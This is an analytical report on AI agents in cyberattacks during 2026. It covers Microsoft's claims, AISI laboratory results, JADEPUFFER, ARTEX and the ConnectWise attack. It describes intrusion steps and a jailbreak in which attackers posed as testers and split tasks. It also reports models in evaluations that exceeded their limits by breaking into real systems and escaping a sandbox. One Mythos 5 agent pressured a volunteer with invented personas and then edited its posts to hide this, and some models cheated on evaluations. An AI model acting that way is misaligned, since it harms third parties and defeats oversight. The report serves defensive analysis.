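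AI has changed how a thief searches for credentials on a developer's computer, and defenders have to respond by limiting what AI tools can read and logging what those tools do. This counts as a new method only if the definition of a method includes how the thief searches, not just the theft of credentials from a developer's computer. Microsoft's statement holds for most of the attacks it describes, but its categories are broad enough to hide this sort of change.

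Attackers can also get past a defence by working faster, without any new method. Suppose a company's security staff take four hours to act on an alert. They can stop an intruder who needs two days to reach the payroll database, but not one who needs 20 minutes, even if both use the same stolen password and set off the same alert. The alert still helps against the faster intruder if it automatically suspends the account.

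## What counts as an autonomous intrusion, and what laboratory tests show

Microsoft's boldest claim is that AI agents have begun to decide for themselves what to do next during an intrusion. An intruder who uses AI only to read files faster still makes those decisions. Microsoft's claim is hard to check because people use "autonomous" for very different amounts of human control. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, declares that autonomous hacking has arrived but also says that people still step in at "critical decision points".

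How autonomous an intrusion is depends partly on who chooses the target, plans the attack, carries out the steps, and works out what to do when a step fails.

| Degree of autonomy | Target | Plan | Steps | Recovery from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as adviser | person | person | person | person, who may ask the model |
| Agent under direction | person | person, with the model's help | mostly the agent | agent for small errors, person for large ones |
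| Autonomous intrusion | person | agent | agent | agent |
| Self-directed intrusion | agent | agent | agent | agent |

In an autonomous intrusion, a person may still choose the target. A criminal who tells an agent to attack a company and comes back the next day hasn't directed the break-in. Real attacks won't always fit one category, because an agent might spread through a network unaided while a person negotiates the ransom.

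The degree of autonomy also depends on the system around the model. Booz Allen argues for assessing the whole system, including the tools and the harness that runs the model. A model that can only give advice in a chat window can act if someone connects it to a command line and lets it keep going.

### Agents and scripts

A script is a program that follows instructions fixed in advance. It can run against thousands of machines with nobody watching, and computer worms have spread that way since the 1980s. But its author has to foresee each problem and write a response to it.

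Suppose an agent and a script both have a stolen password for a file server, and the server rejects it. The script moves to the next server on its list or stops. The agent can read the error message, notice that the account has expired and look for a newer one in the files it already has. If that fails, it can look elsewhere for a backup of the same data.

Speed is poor evidence of an agent, as it was in June's mass email campaign, and so is round-the-clock activity. A log showing the intruder adapting its plan to an unexpected obstacle within seconds would be much better evidence. Even that can be ambiguous, because a good script has many branches and agents often write their own scripts.

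Some malware falls in between. The Android program PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to choose each tap based on the last screen, so it is technically a small agent. But it does one narrow job on one phone, which is far less than planning an intrusion.

### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft describes three stages: an AI-assisted campaign from September to November 2025, complete attacks in laboratories from April to June 2026, and real autonomous attacks of increasing complexity from July. DIGIT reports that Microsoft saw AI move within about six months from mostly assisting people towards directing activity and carrying out parts of attacks.

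Microsoft says AI assisted in orchestrating the 2025 espionage campaign, while Anthropic called it an attack orchestrated predominantly by AI (Smith, 2025, in Fortune). Both descriptions place the campaign roughly at "agent under direction". The laboratory attacks belong one row lower in the table, because the testers chose the target and the agents did everything else. The real cases from July, such as JADEPUFFER, are harder to place because a victim's records may not show how much a person was directing.

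These stages don't form a single sequence, because laboratory runs show what a model can do in favourable conditions, while real cases show what somebody succeeded in doing. The espionage campaign hit real organizations months before any model completed the laboratory test that Microsoft cites, presumably because people supplied what the model lacked.

### One test, described twice

For the laboratory stage, Microsoft's cheat sheet says that Mythos and GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on an emulated company network without human help. It then appears to describe a second experiment, saying that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) "reached a similar finding independently" with a simulation that would take a person about 20 hours.

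But according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute's simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The two models and the lack of defenders also match. Microsoft could have run a separate test that happened to have the same number of steps, but the cheat sheet much more likely describes one test twice. In that case, the finding has no independent confirmation.

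The simulated network has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts inside it, so it doesn't need to find a way in. Experts planted a chain of weaknesses that leads to control of the whole network, and the agent has to discover and use them in order. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Results published | Complete runs | Average steps, of 32 |
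|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April and May 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The lower figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The higher one and the better result for Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By the summer, four closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) had completed the test, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is AISI's American counterpart. The most capable American models were then reaching step 28.5 on average, so the test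 can measure little further progress.

Microsoft's word "completed" is therefore accurate, but in the first published results both models failed most of the time. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so ten runs are too few to distinguish Mythos Preview's first version from GPT-5.5.

Small gains in reliability make a large difference over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each one 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs, while one that completed each step 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this helps explain how a newer version of the same model could double its score within weeks. Error recovery matters for the same reason, since an agent that can retry a failed step rarely loses the whole run.

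Isolated tasks are easier for the models than the network simulation. AISI has standalone hacking exercises, six of which would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, so length alone evidently isn't the main obstacle. In the network simulation, the agent also has to remember what it found on one machine and recognize that it is useful on another.

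The institute measures the trend by the length of task, in hours of expert work, that models complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because it is based on few long tasks and few models, and experts only estimated how long most of the tasks take.

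Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so its scores may understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve. But AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating inflates a score if the model exploits a mistake in the test that no company network would contain, but not if the unintended route would also work on a real network.

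### What changes when someone is watching

The simulated network had no staff looking for intruders and no security software to block them. The test also did not penalize the agent for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The laboratory tests don't measure stealth, or whether an agent can keep going after defenders close the account it was using. With nobody watching, an agent can try ten passwords, scan every machine and repeat a failed step until it works. In a company with good monitoring, any of those actions might lead someone to disconnect the machine.

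Suppose each of the 32 steps carries a 5% chance of an alarm that ends the attack. The intruder would get through all of them unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). A model that finishes 60% of its undefended runs would then finish about 12%. At a 1% chance per step, it would finish about 43%. The laboratory scores don't show which alarm rate is more realistic, and the rate probably differs a lot between companies.

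Even a 12% success rate would be enough for some criminals. A ransomware group that doesn't care whom it hits could send the same agent against 100 similar companies and expect about a dozen successes. The agent would be much less useful to a spy who wants one particular company's files.

The institute has since built harder tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new networks with stronger security. Each model had 10 attempts on each of the first two networks and 12 on the last. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

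| Network | Where the agent starts | Protection | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | inside | antivirus on every machine, stricter logins, signed traffic | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | outside, facing one vulnerable website | patched machines, accounts with fewer rights | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | not given | no planted route and no known way to take it over | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

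Doing Life Advanced fills an important gap because the agent has to get in by itself. In the one success there, the agent went from the public internet to control of the network. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed on Zero Energy. Security reviewers had found no way to take over that network, so the models must have found something the reviewers missed. This is the most impressive laboratory result so far, and it came within months of the tests that Microsoft cites.

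Real companies have other defenses besides antivirus software, though. An agent can see that the antivirus blocked its program, change the program and try again, but in a company the first blocked attempt could also alert a person. The new networks still have no active defenders, incident response or penalty for alerts. They also have no cloud services, where many companies now keep their data.

AISI has come closer to testing detection on its own research platform. In July it described having several models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the platform, which had the same detection systems and defences as the live version. AISI said every model found something worth patching. A set-up like this can record which of an agent's actions raise an alarm, but searching for weaknesses isn't the same as trying to take over a whole network while staff fight back. In April AISI said it would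 build simulations with active monitoring and real-time response, which would be the most useful next step.

### How soon anyone can download the same ability

Developers of closed models can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, loses these controls because anyone can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Open-weight models take time to match the best closed ones, which gives defenders some warning.

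Microsoft estimates the delay for orchestrating attacks at about seven months, which closely matches a result in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On The Last Ones, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. On AISI's isolated tasks, the gap was four months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

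Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reached a similar estimate with a newer model, GLM-5.3. Barry used Epoch's index of cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly reward building exploits, so the agreement with Microsoft is reassuring but doesn't directly confirm the figure for whole attacks.

The delay also depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs in July, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But its average run reached step 17, close to the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months before Kimi K3. The average is the better guide because a single success could be luck.

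Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and matched it on the new networks. People could not run it privately until November, when its developer published the weights. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. With only 10 to 12 attempts on each network, the tests could easily miss a modest difference between the two models.

Even if the delay stays steady, the danger can grow if the closed models improve quickly. In spring 2026, few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, and the testers who measured its hacking ability had versions with safeguards switched off. Closed models' scores therefore overstate what an ordinary criminal with an account could do. The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, refused none of the tasks. Each successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal. If failed runs cost as much, an attacker would pay about $140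 per success on the network with antivirus, far less than a skilled person would charge for the work.

### Break-ins that nobody intended

In summer 2026, AI models also broke into real systems while their developers were testing them. These incidents are a good test of the definition because an agent chose and carried out the steps, but no person wanted the attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's AI-driven search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed that case at first, and a wider search of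 481 million found no more.

Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is investigating independently, with access to transcripts and employees.

Other testers had similar incidents, and the models reached the internet in different ways:

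| Tester | How the models reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a misconfiguration | entered systems of outside organizations |
| OpenAI | broke out of an isolated test environment | entered another company's live network |
| UK institute | testers deliberately allowed it | tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project |

Booz Allen says that in OpenAI's case, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, the model discovered new vulnerabilities and completed an entire intrusion by itself. The consultancy treats the case as a milestone in autonomous hacking, and it is a milestone in demonstrated ability.

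The British case is the best documented. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project. When the volunteer refused, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Agents also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

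The testers' mistakes contributed, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The 9 runs out of 43 don't give a rate for ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards and most of the actions came from one sustained effort. The problem may not be confined to one developer's models. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

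The Anthropic and OpenAI cases meet the definition of an autonomous intrusion because the agents got into real systems and nobody directed the steps. The British case was an attempt at one. These intrusions were more autonomous than a criminal's in the choice of target, since the testers had set the agents a simulated target and the agents went after real ones that no person had picked.

The definition still works, but it doesn't cover intent, which any count needs to record separately. Including these incidents in a tally of autonomous intrusions in mid-2026 would show what agents can do outside a laboratory, but it would exaggerate how much criminals were using agents. As DIGIT notes, Microsoft's report treats the danger separately, under the heading of misalignment, where an AI system acts against its operator's intentions.

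The incidents also provide some evidence about real systems, which the simulations can't, because the organizations didn't know a test was coming and had their usual defences. But the cases came to light because the models succeeded or drew attention, and without a count of failed attempts they don't give a success rate. An agent that enters a company by accident may also leave the same traces in the company's logs as a criminal's agent would, so investigators need evidence from the operator's side to learn what the operator wanted.

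## Real intrusions attributed to AI agents

Investigators seldom see an attack from the attackers' side. Anthropic saw the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 from that side because the attackers used its model, Claude, to run it.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them.

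The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools. To get past the model's safety rules, they posed as a security company doing authorized tests and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a system and what data to take.

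Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a unit of work. Someone who makes five decisions while an agent sends thousands of requests takes far less than 1% of the actions, but still chooses whom to attack and what to steal. This campaign therefore counts as the work of an agent under human direction, not as an autonomous intrusion.

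Claude also sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as secrets it had discovered, so its operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that help other defenders look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that attackers could get the model to comply so much more than other users could. Anthropic's announcement originally stated that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often multiple per second.

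The corrected speed is still faster than a person could type, so it still supports the argument that an agent was involved, but the original figure was a large mistake in a prominent claim. Tentler's objection has become weaker, because models completed whole attacks in the UK institute's laboratory the following spring. Beaumont's objection is as strong as before, because outsiders can't check the case without the victims' names or technical traces. The story also makes Anthropic's own product look powerful, although easy to misuse.

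### JADEPUFFER

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig believes is the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Sysdig observed the operation by watching a server under attack, and JADEPUFFER is its name for the operator.

The agent got in through Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. One Langflow function didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server over the internet could run code on it. The agent searched the server for cryptocurrency wallets, database passwords, and keys to AI services and cloud accounts. It copied Langflow's own database, then found a file store that still used its default password and took a file of credentials from it. It also set up a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

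The real target was a different server, which ran a production database and Nacos, a service that stores the settings other programs need. The agent signed in to the database with full administrator rights. Sysdig doesn't know where that login came from. The agent then attacked Nacos in several ways, using a flaw from 2021 and a default security key that has been public since 2020, and gave itself an administrator account.

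Next it encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos and deleted the original table and the table of past versions. It left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and a contact email, then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the attacker had already backed up the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

The victim probably can't recover the settings even by paying, because the agent generated a random encryption key and didn't save it or send it anywhere. The agent displayed the key once, so the operator might still have it in a log of the agent's output. Sysdig reconstructed this part of the attack from programs the agent sent through the Langflow server. Those programs show in detail what the agent set out to do, but the victim's records would be better evidence of the final damage.

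### Thirty-one seconds

Clark gives four reasons for thinking that a model ran the attack. The most precise comes from the moment when the agent's new Nacos account didn't work:

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | created the administrator account |
| 19:34:36 | tried to sign in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | tested two possible causes at once |
| 19:35:07 | deleted the account and recreated it by another method |
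| 19:35:18 | signed in |

The first attempt had probably stored a blank instead of the scrambled password. The agent wrote a 15-line fix within 31 seconds of the failed login. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the correction, which is surely true of someone working by hand.

A script could have done this if its author had foreseen the error, but the agent made similar corrections across more than 600 separate programs sent in a short time, which a fixed script would not explain well. When a database could not be deleted because other data depended on it, the agent switched off the check blocking the deletion, deleted the database and switched the check back on. When it learned that the victim had replaced the default key, it stopped trying to forge a login with that key.

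These timings don't rule out human supervision, though. Many programming agents can pause for a person to approve each action, and an operator who kept pressing "yes" would leave almost the same timestamps.

Clark's second reason is that the agent's code was full of explanations, including notes on which databases would bring the best return. People seldom annotate code they will use only once, but models routinely do. As with the labelled decoy code in CANFAIL, this shows that a model wrote the code, but not when it did so or who decided to run it.

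The third reason could be the best of the four. Someone had planted a passage of ordinary text on the target, and in sessions weeks apart the agent responded in a way that made sense only if it had understood the passage. A script couldn't have done this unless its author had anticipated the text. Clark gives neither the text nor the agent's response, perhaps so that the trick keeps working, so readers have to trust Sysdig's judgement. The word "planted" suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy researchers had set up to attract attackers, in which case the only real victim was the owner of the database server.

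The fourth reason is very weak evidence. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The operator may instead have supplied it, since it is a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions. Clark says Sysdig can't tell which happened.

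### What people did for JADEPUFFER

Sysdig's phrase "end-to-end" covers the technical attack but not the preparation. According to AInauten's *The ‘first’ AI-run ransomware attack still needed a human*, Clark said a person chose the victim, set up the servers that controlled the attack and supplied the stolen database login. Silicon Canals argues that if people still have to do this for each victim, the bottleneck has only moved. The login matters most, because without it the agent would have had to find another way into the database.

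*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports similar doubts from Aaron Walton of the security company Expel. Walton thinks a person was still directing the model. He thinks that person was unskilled, since the attack kept no decryption key. A criminal who can't restore victims' files will soon have trouble persuading others to pay.

An intrusion can be autonomous even if a person chose the target, as long as nobody steered the agent after it started. Sysdig can't see the agent's instructions, which could have been one sentence or a detailed plan. JADEPUFFER is therefore probably an autonomous intrusion, with good evidence that a model handled the errors but less evidence about who planned the attack.

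*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the operator's agent returned to the same Langflow server soon after Sysdig published its findings in July. It used the same flaw, which had been in CISA's catalogue since May 2025. This time it brought ENCFORGE, a finished ransomware program that encrypts about 180 file types, including those that hold trained AI models. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one such model costs $75,000 to $500,000. ENCFORGE also stores its encryption key in a form the operator can unlock, so victims who pay could get their files back.

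The agent tried to download the ENCFORGE ransomware, but the download failed. Over about the next five and a half minutes, it wrote and revised scripts to break out of its container and run the ransomware on the host machine. This is another sign of an agent, as Clark argues, because a fixed script would have stopped. But Clark also notes that the file on the attacker's server had a slightly different name from the one the agent requested. The agent may have written all those scripts to run a file it never had, when it only needed to correct the name.

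### The Azure deletions

Microsoft links a third attack to the same operator, which it calls Storm-3168. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes the attack as an agent-driven one on a customer's Azure cloud. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) dates it to early June 2026.

That date doesn't quite match Microsoft's timeline, in which real autonomous attacks begin in July. Sysdig published its first account on July 1, so the attack it describes must also have happened in June or earlier. July seems to be when the public learned of such attacks. The laboratory tests and the first real cases overlapped, and both attacks fall within Microsoft's reporting year.

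The attacker had taken over two service principals, the identities that programs use to sign in. It used one to look around for nearly 16 hours. It started using the other 90 minutes later, and listed virtual machines and resource groups in two subscriptions within five seconds. After 16 hours, the attacker read the settings of web applications, probably to look for credentials, and then began to destroy things. The attack lasted about 18 hours.

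| Activity | Operations | Duration | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with the first identity | over 300 | nearly 16 hours | about 3 minutes |
| Destruction and credential collection with the second | over 150 | 35 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Attempts to delete storage accounts | over 100 | about 7 minutes | 4 seconds |

Nobody could comfortably delete a storage account every four seconds by clicking through menus, but anyone who can program could write a short script to delete each account on a list, and it might well run faster. Reads three minutes apart could come from a person, an agent or a script with pauses. The average also hides any bursts, so exact timestamps would be more useful than the totals.

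The attacker's failed attempts to delete several databases are more informative. Every attempt failed because the request specified a version of Azure's interface that didn't support that type of database. Azure normally responds to this error with a list of supported versions, so an agent that read the response should have fixed the problem as quickly as JADEPUFFER fixed its broken account.

An agent may have written a deletion script with an outdated version number, a common mistake for models because their training data is old, and then failed to check the results. Alternatively, the agent may have run out of time or lost access, or the attacker may have used an ordinary script for this part. The mistake saved the databases, but the attacker deleted most of the storage accounts it targeted. It also attacked a key store and the locks that protect resources from deletion, which suggests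 it meant to make recovery harder.

The speed and the list of operations can't show that an agent was at work, so the case depends on other evidence, such as the link to JADEPUFFER. Even that link only makes an agent more likely, since an operator who has an agent can still run a script. Some traces separate the possibilities much better than others:

| Trace | Could a fixed script leave it? | Could a person leave it? |
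|---|---|---|
| Many operations a minute | yes | only with a script |
| Explanations throughout the code | yes, if a model wrote it earlier | rarely |
| A specific fix seconds after an unexpected error | no | only with a model's help |
| A response to text found during the attack | no | yes, but more slowly |
| Files belonging to a known AI attack tool | no, unless planted | no, unless planted |
| The whole exchange in an AI company's records | no | no |

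Evidence from AI companies' records, like the one Anthropic had in 2025, may become rarer because no AI company has such a record when attackers run open-weight models themselves. Microsoft researcher Geoff McDonald guessed that JADEPUFFER's operator was using an open-weight model with its safety training removed, according to Silicon Canals. Google suspects that a group linked to China broke into cloud systems and installed an open-weight model there, The Hacker News reported in *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

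### An attack agent that anyone could download

In the autumn, investigators began to find traces of ARTEX, a framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A Chinese developer published ARTEX in July 2026, and in September it won a competition run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which summarizes research by the cloud security company Wiz.

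The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. A planner agent picks each step, and worker agents carry it out with ordinary security tools. Every result goes into a shared map of machines and findings, which the planner uses to pick the next step. ARTEX can use any model, so an attacker banned by one AI company can switch to another company's model or run an open-weight model privately.

Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks. Investigators found traces of it in attacks on South Korean banks in late September and on Japanese companies in October. On October 8 the developer condemned the misuse and stopped publishing the code, but this came too late to have much effect because other users had already made more than 12,000 copies of the project on GitHub. Most of those copies presumably belong to curious programmers and honest testers.

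### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

The largest published ARTEX case appeared three weeks after Microsoft's annual report. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. According to Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026), Microsoft made the connection by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise, one of the victims, had published with addresses from its own investigations.

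Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organizations since September. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) describes two operations in mid-October with very different results. In the first, the group spent four days guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organizations, and all of its more than 151,000 attempts failed.

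The next day it turned to ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. One of its services, Cloud Backup, copies customers' data from Microsoft 365, so the customers had already given it access to their accounts. The attackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to sign in as that application. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker goes through a supplier to reach its customers.

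After signing in to some customers' systems, the agents explored the user directory, added their own credentials to applications so that they could return, and changed groups and privileged roles. Microsoft says the group sometimes gained privileged access less than three hours after it first targeted an organization. Some other accounts of ARTEX report "minutes" rather than hours, perhaps because they start timing after the break-in.

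Microsoft didn't say how many customers were compromised. It wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas of its cloud. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* more carefully describes these as attempted sign-ins. Microsoft says most of the targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". A successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean that the attackers read or stole anything. ConnectWise had to shut down some of its services on a Saturday and began restoring them the following Wednesday.

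### How much of it was the agent?

Most press accounts repeat the figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Kapko also gives it as the peak rate of failures in the earlier password-guessing campaign. That campaign averaged about 26 a minute over four days (151,000 ÷ 5,760 minutes), so the peak was roughly 110 times the average.

Even the peak speed is poor evidence of AI, because password-guessing programs were that fast long before language models. Details in Greig's account also make an intelligent agent seem less likely to have done this part. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout response, meaning Microsoft's systems had already blocked the account, and 48 accounts each received more than 1,000 failed attempts. A person would have stopped, and an agent reading the replies should have too. An agent may still have started an ordinary guessing tool and left it running.

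The steps after sign-in are better evidence because each customer's directory is different, and an attacker has to work out which applications and roles in it are useful. Wiz found signs of the same kind of reading in Storm-0940's wider campaign against software companies. Within minutes of first contact, the agent began downloading a target's web code, settings and interface documentation and used them to look for ways around the login. A scanner can also download these files, but it can't do much with documentation written for people.

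The security company Huntress also had data from the ConnectWise attack. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes its evidence as consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent, and summarizes it as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". This is probably the most realistic description of a large attack in late 2026. A person sets the direction, an agent handles the differences between victims, and scripts do the repetitive work because they are cheaper and faster than a model.

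Microsoft argues that agents can also work at night, at weekends and on several routes into a system at once. Scripts can do that as well, but someone has to look at their results, whereas an agent can act on a useful credential as soon as it finds one.

### Leaked keys and other frameworks

Storm-3168 and Storm-0940 both got in using program identities, as did the attackers described in Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026). These attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that let an application prove its identity to Microsoft's cloud, which programmers sometimes publish by accident in code they share. The agents then signed in as the application and took further actions inside the organization.

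People have long searched public code for secrets, and free scanners do it well. Agents help with the next step, which is trying each secret, seeing what it allows and deciding what to do with it. A leaked secret may open a forgotten test system or a company's entire email. Sorting through thousands of them used to take an attacker many hours, so most probably went unused. If agents can do the sorting, a programmer's small mistake becomes more dangerous, even though the attack is no cleverer.

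Program identities also suit an agent because using one doesn't require answering a prompt on a phone, as logging in to an employee's account with multifactor authentication does. Defenders expect programs to make many requests at odd hours, so an intruder that does the same is harder to notice.

Google has seen enough of these attacks to treat them as a category, and its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises on defending against "highly-automated intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. In September, Google had written that the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from prompting a model to having agents run a sequence of tasks. Its main example, according to The Hacker News, was a criminal group that used a system of several agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours.

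Google's term "highly automated" is more cautious than the headlines because it allows for a person in charge. The Hacker News calls the same group's framework autonomous. The figure of thousands of credentials in six hours measures output, as does the number of Storm-0940's sign-in attempts, and a script that exploits one common flaw on many servers could match it.

### Seventy-two hours in another cloud

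*Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a case from the Israeli security company Sygnia. A lone attacker seeking to extort a company used agentic AI to break into its systems on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finished in 72 hours work that Sygnia thinks would otherwise have taken weeks.

The attacker got an access key through a weakness in a web application, then used AI to simultaneously find more credentials, create ways to return, copy databases, and disrupt services to show the victim what the attacker could do. The disruption included blocking access to stored files and reducing some services to zero capacity. The attack required no new malware or unknown vulnerability, and the victim's weak monitoring helped the attacker.

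If "weeks" means two to four, the attack was about five to nine times as fast as usual. But the usual time is an estimate, not a measurement from another attack. Working on four jobs at once could explain much of the speedup. A small human team could also work in parallel, though it would cost more and have to share the ransom.

Sygnia describes "AI-assisted or agentic workflows", which could mean that either the attacker or the AI chose the steps. The damage to the company would have been much the same in either case. Sygnia's evidence, at least in Muncaster's account, is mainly the speed and amount of activity. On that basis, the case looks most like an agent directed by a person, closer to the 2025 espionage campaign than to JADEPUFFER.

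### Low volumes and human direction

Microsoft's statement that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity is low covers the year to June 2026. It fits the public record for that period, which contains only a handful of well-described cases. Microsoft repeated the statement in November in the cheat sheet for security chiefs, but by then the situation had changed. On October 21, Igor Tsyganskiy, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that "a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks" had been under way since early October, and called the ConnectWise attack one of many.

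The two statements are compatible because they cover different months and use different terms. An "AI-driven" attack could involve enough scripting and human direction that Microsoft wouldn't call it orchestrated by AI. Storm-0940's hundreds of targets are also few compared with everything Microsoft blocks. But a security chief who read the cheat sheet in November and concluded that such attacks were rare would have been relying on information at least four months old.

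Any count of these attacks also has errors in both directions. Investigators will miss agents that write clean code and make no odd mistakes, especially if the model runs on the attacker's own machines. JADEPUFFER was easy to recognize partly because its code included explanations of what it was doing, which an operator could tell the next agent to leave out. Investigators may also label a fast script as an agent, because companies get more attention for reporting an AI attack than an ordinary one.

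The claim that people still direct most complex intrusions has better support. People chose the targets in the espionage campaign and, according to Clark, in JADEPUFFER. Huntress found signs of an operator in the ConnectWise attack, and Sygnia's case had a person behind it throughout. The intrusions with the least human direction are still the accidental ones that came from developers' tests.

But directing an attack takes much less effort than it used to. At four to six decisions per campaign, attacking 30 organizations requires 120 to 180 decisions. If each takes ten minutes, one person can make them all in 20 to 30 hours, less than a working week.

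## Whether attackers gain more from AI than defenders

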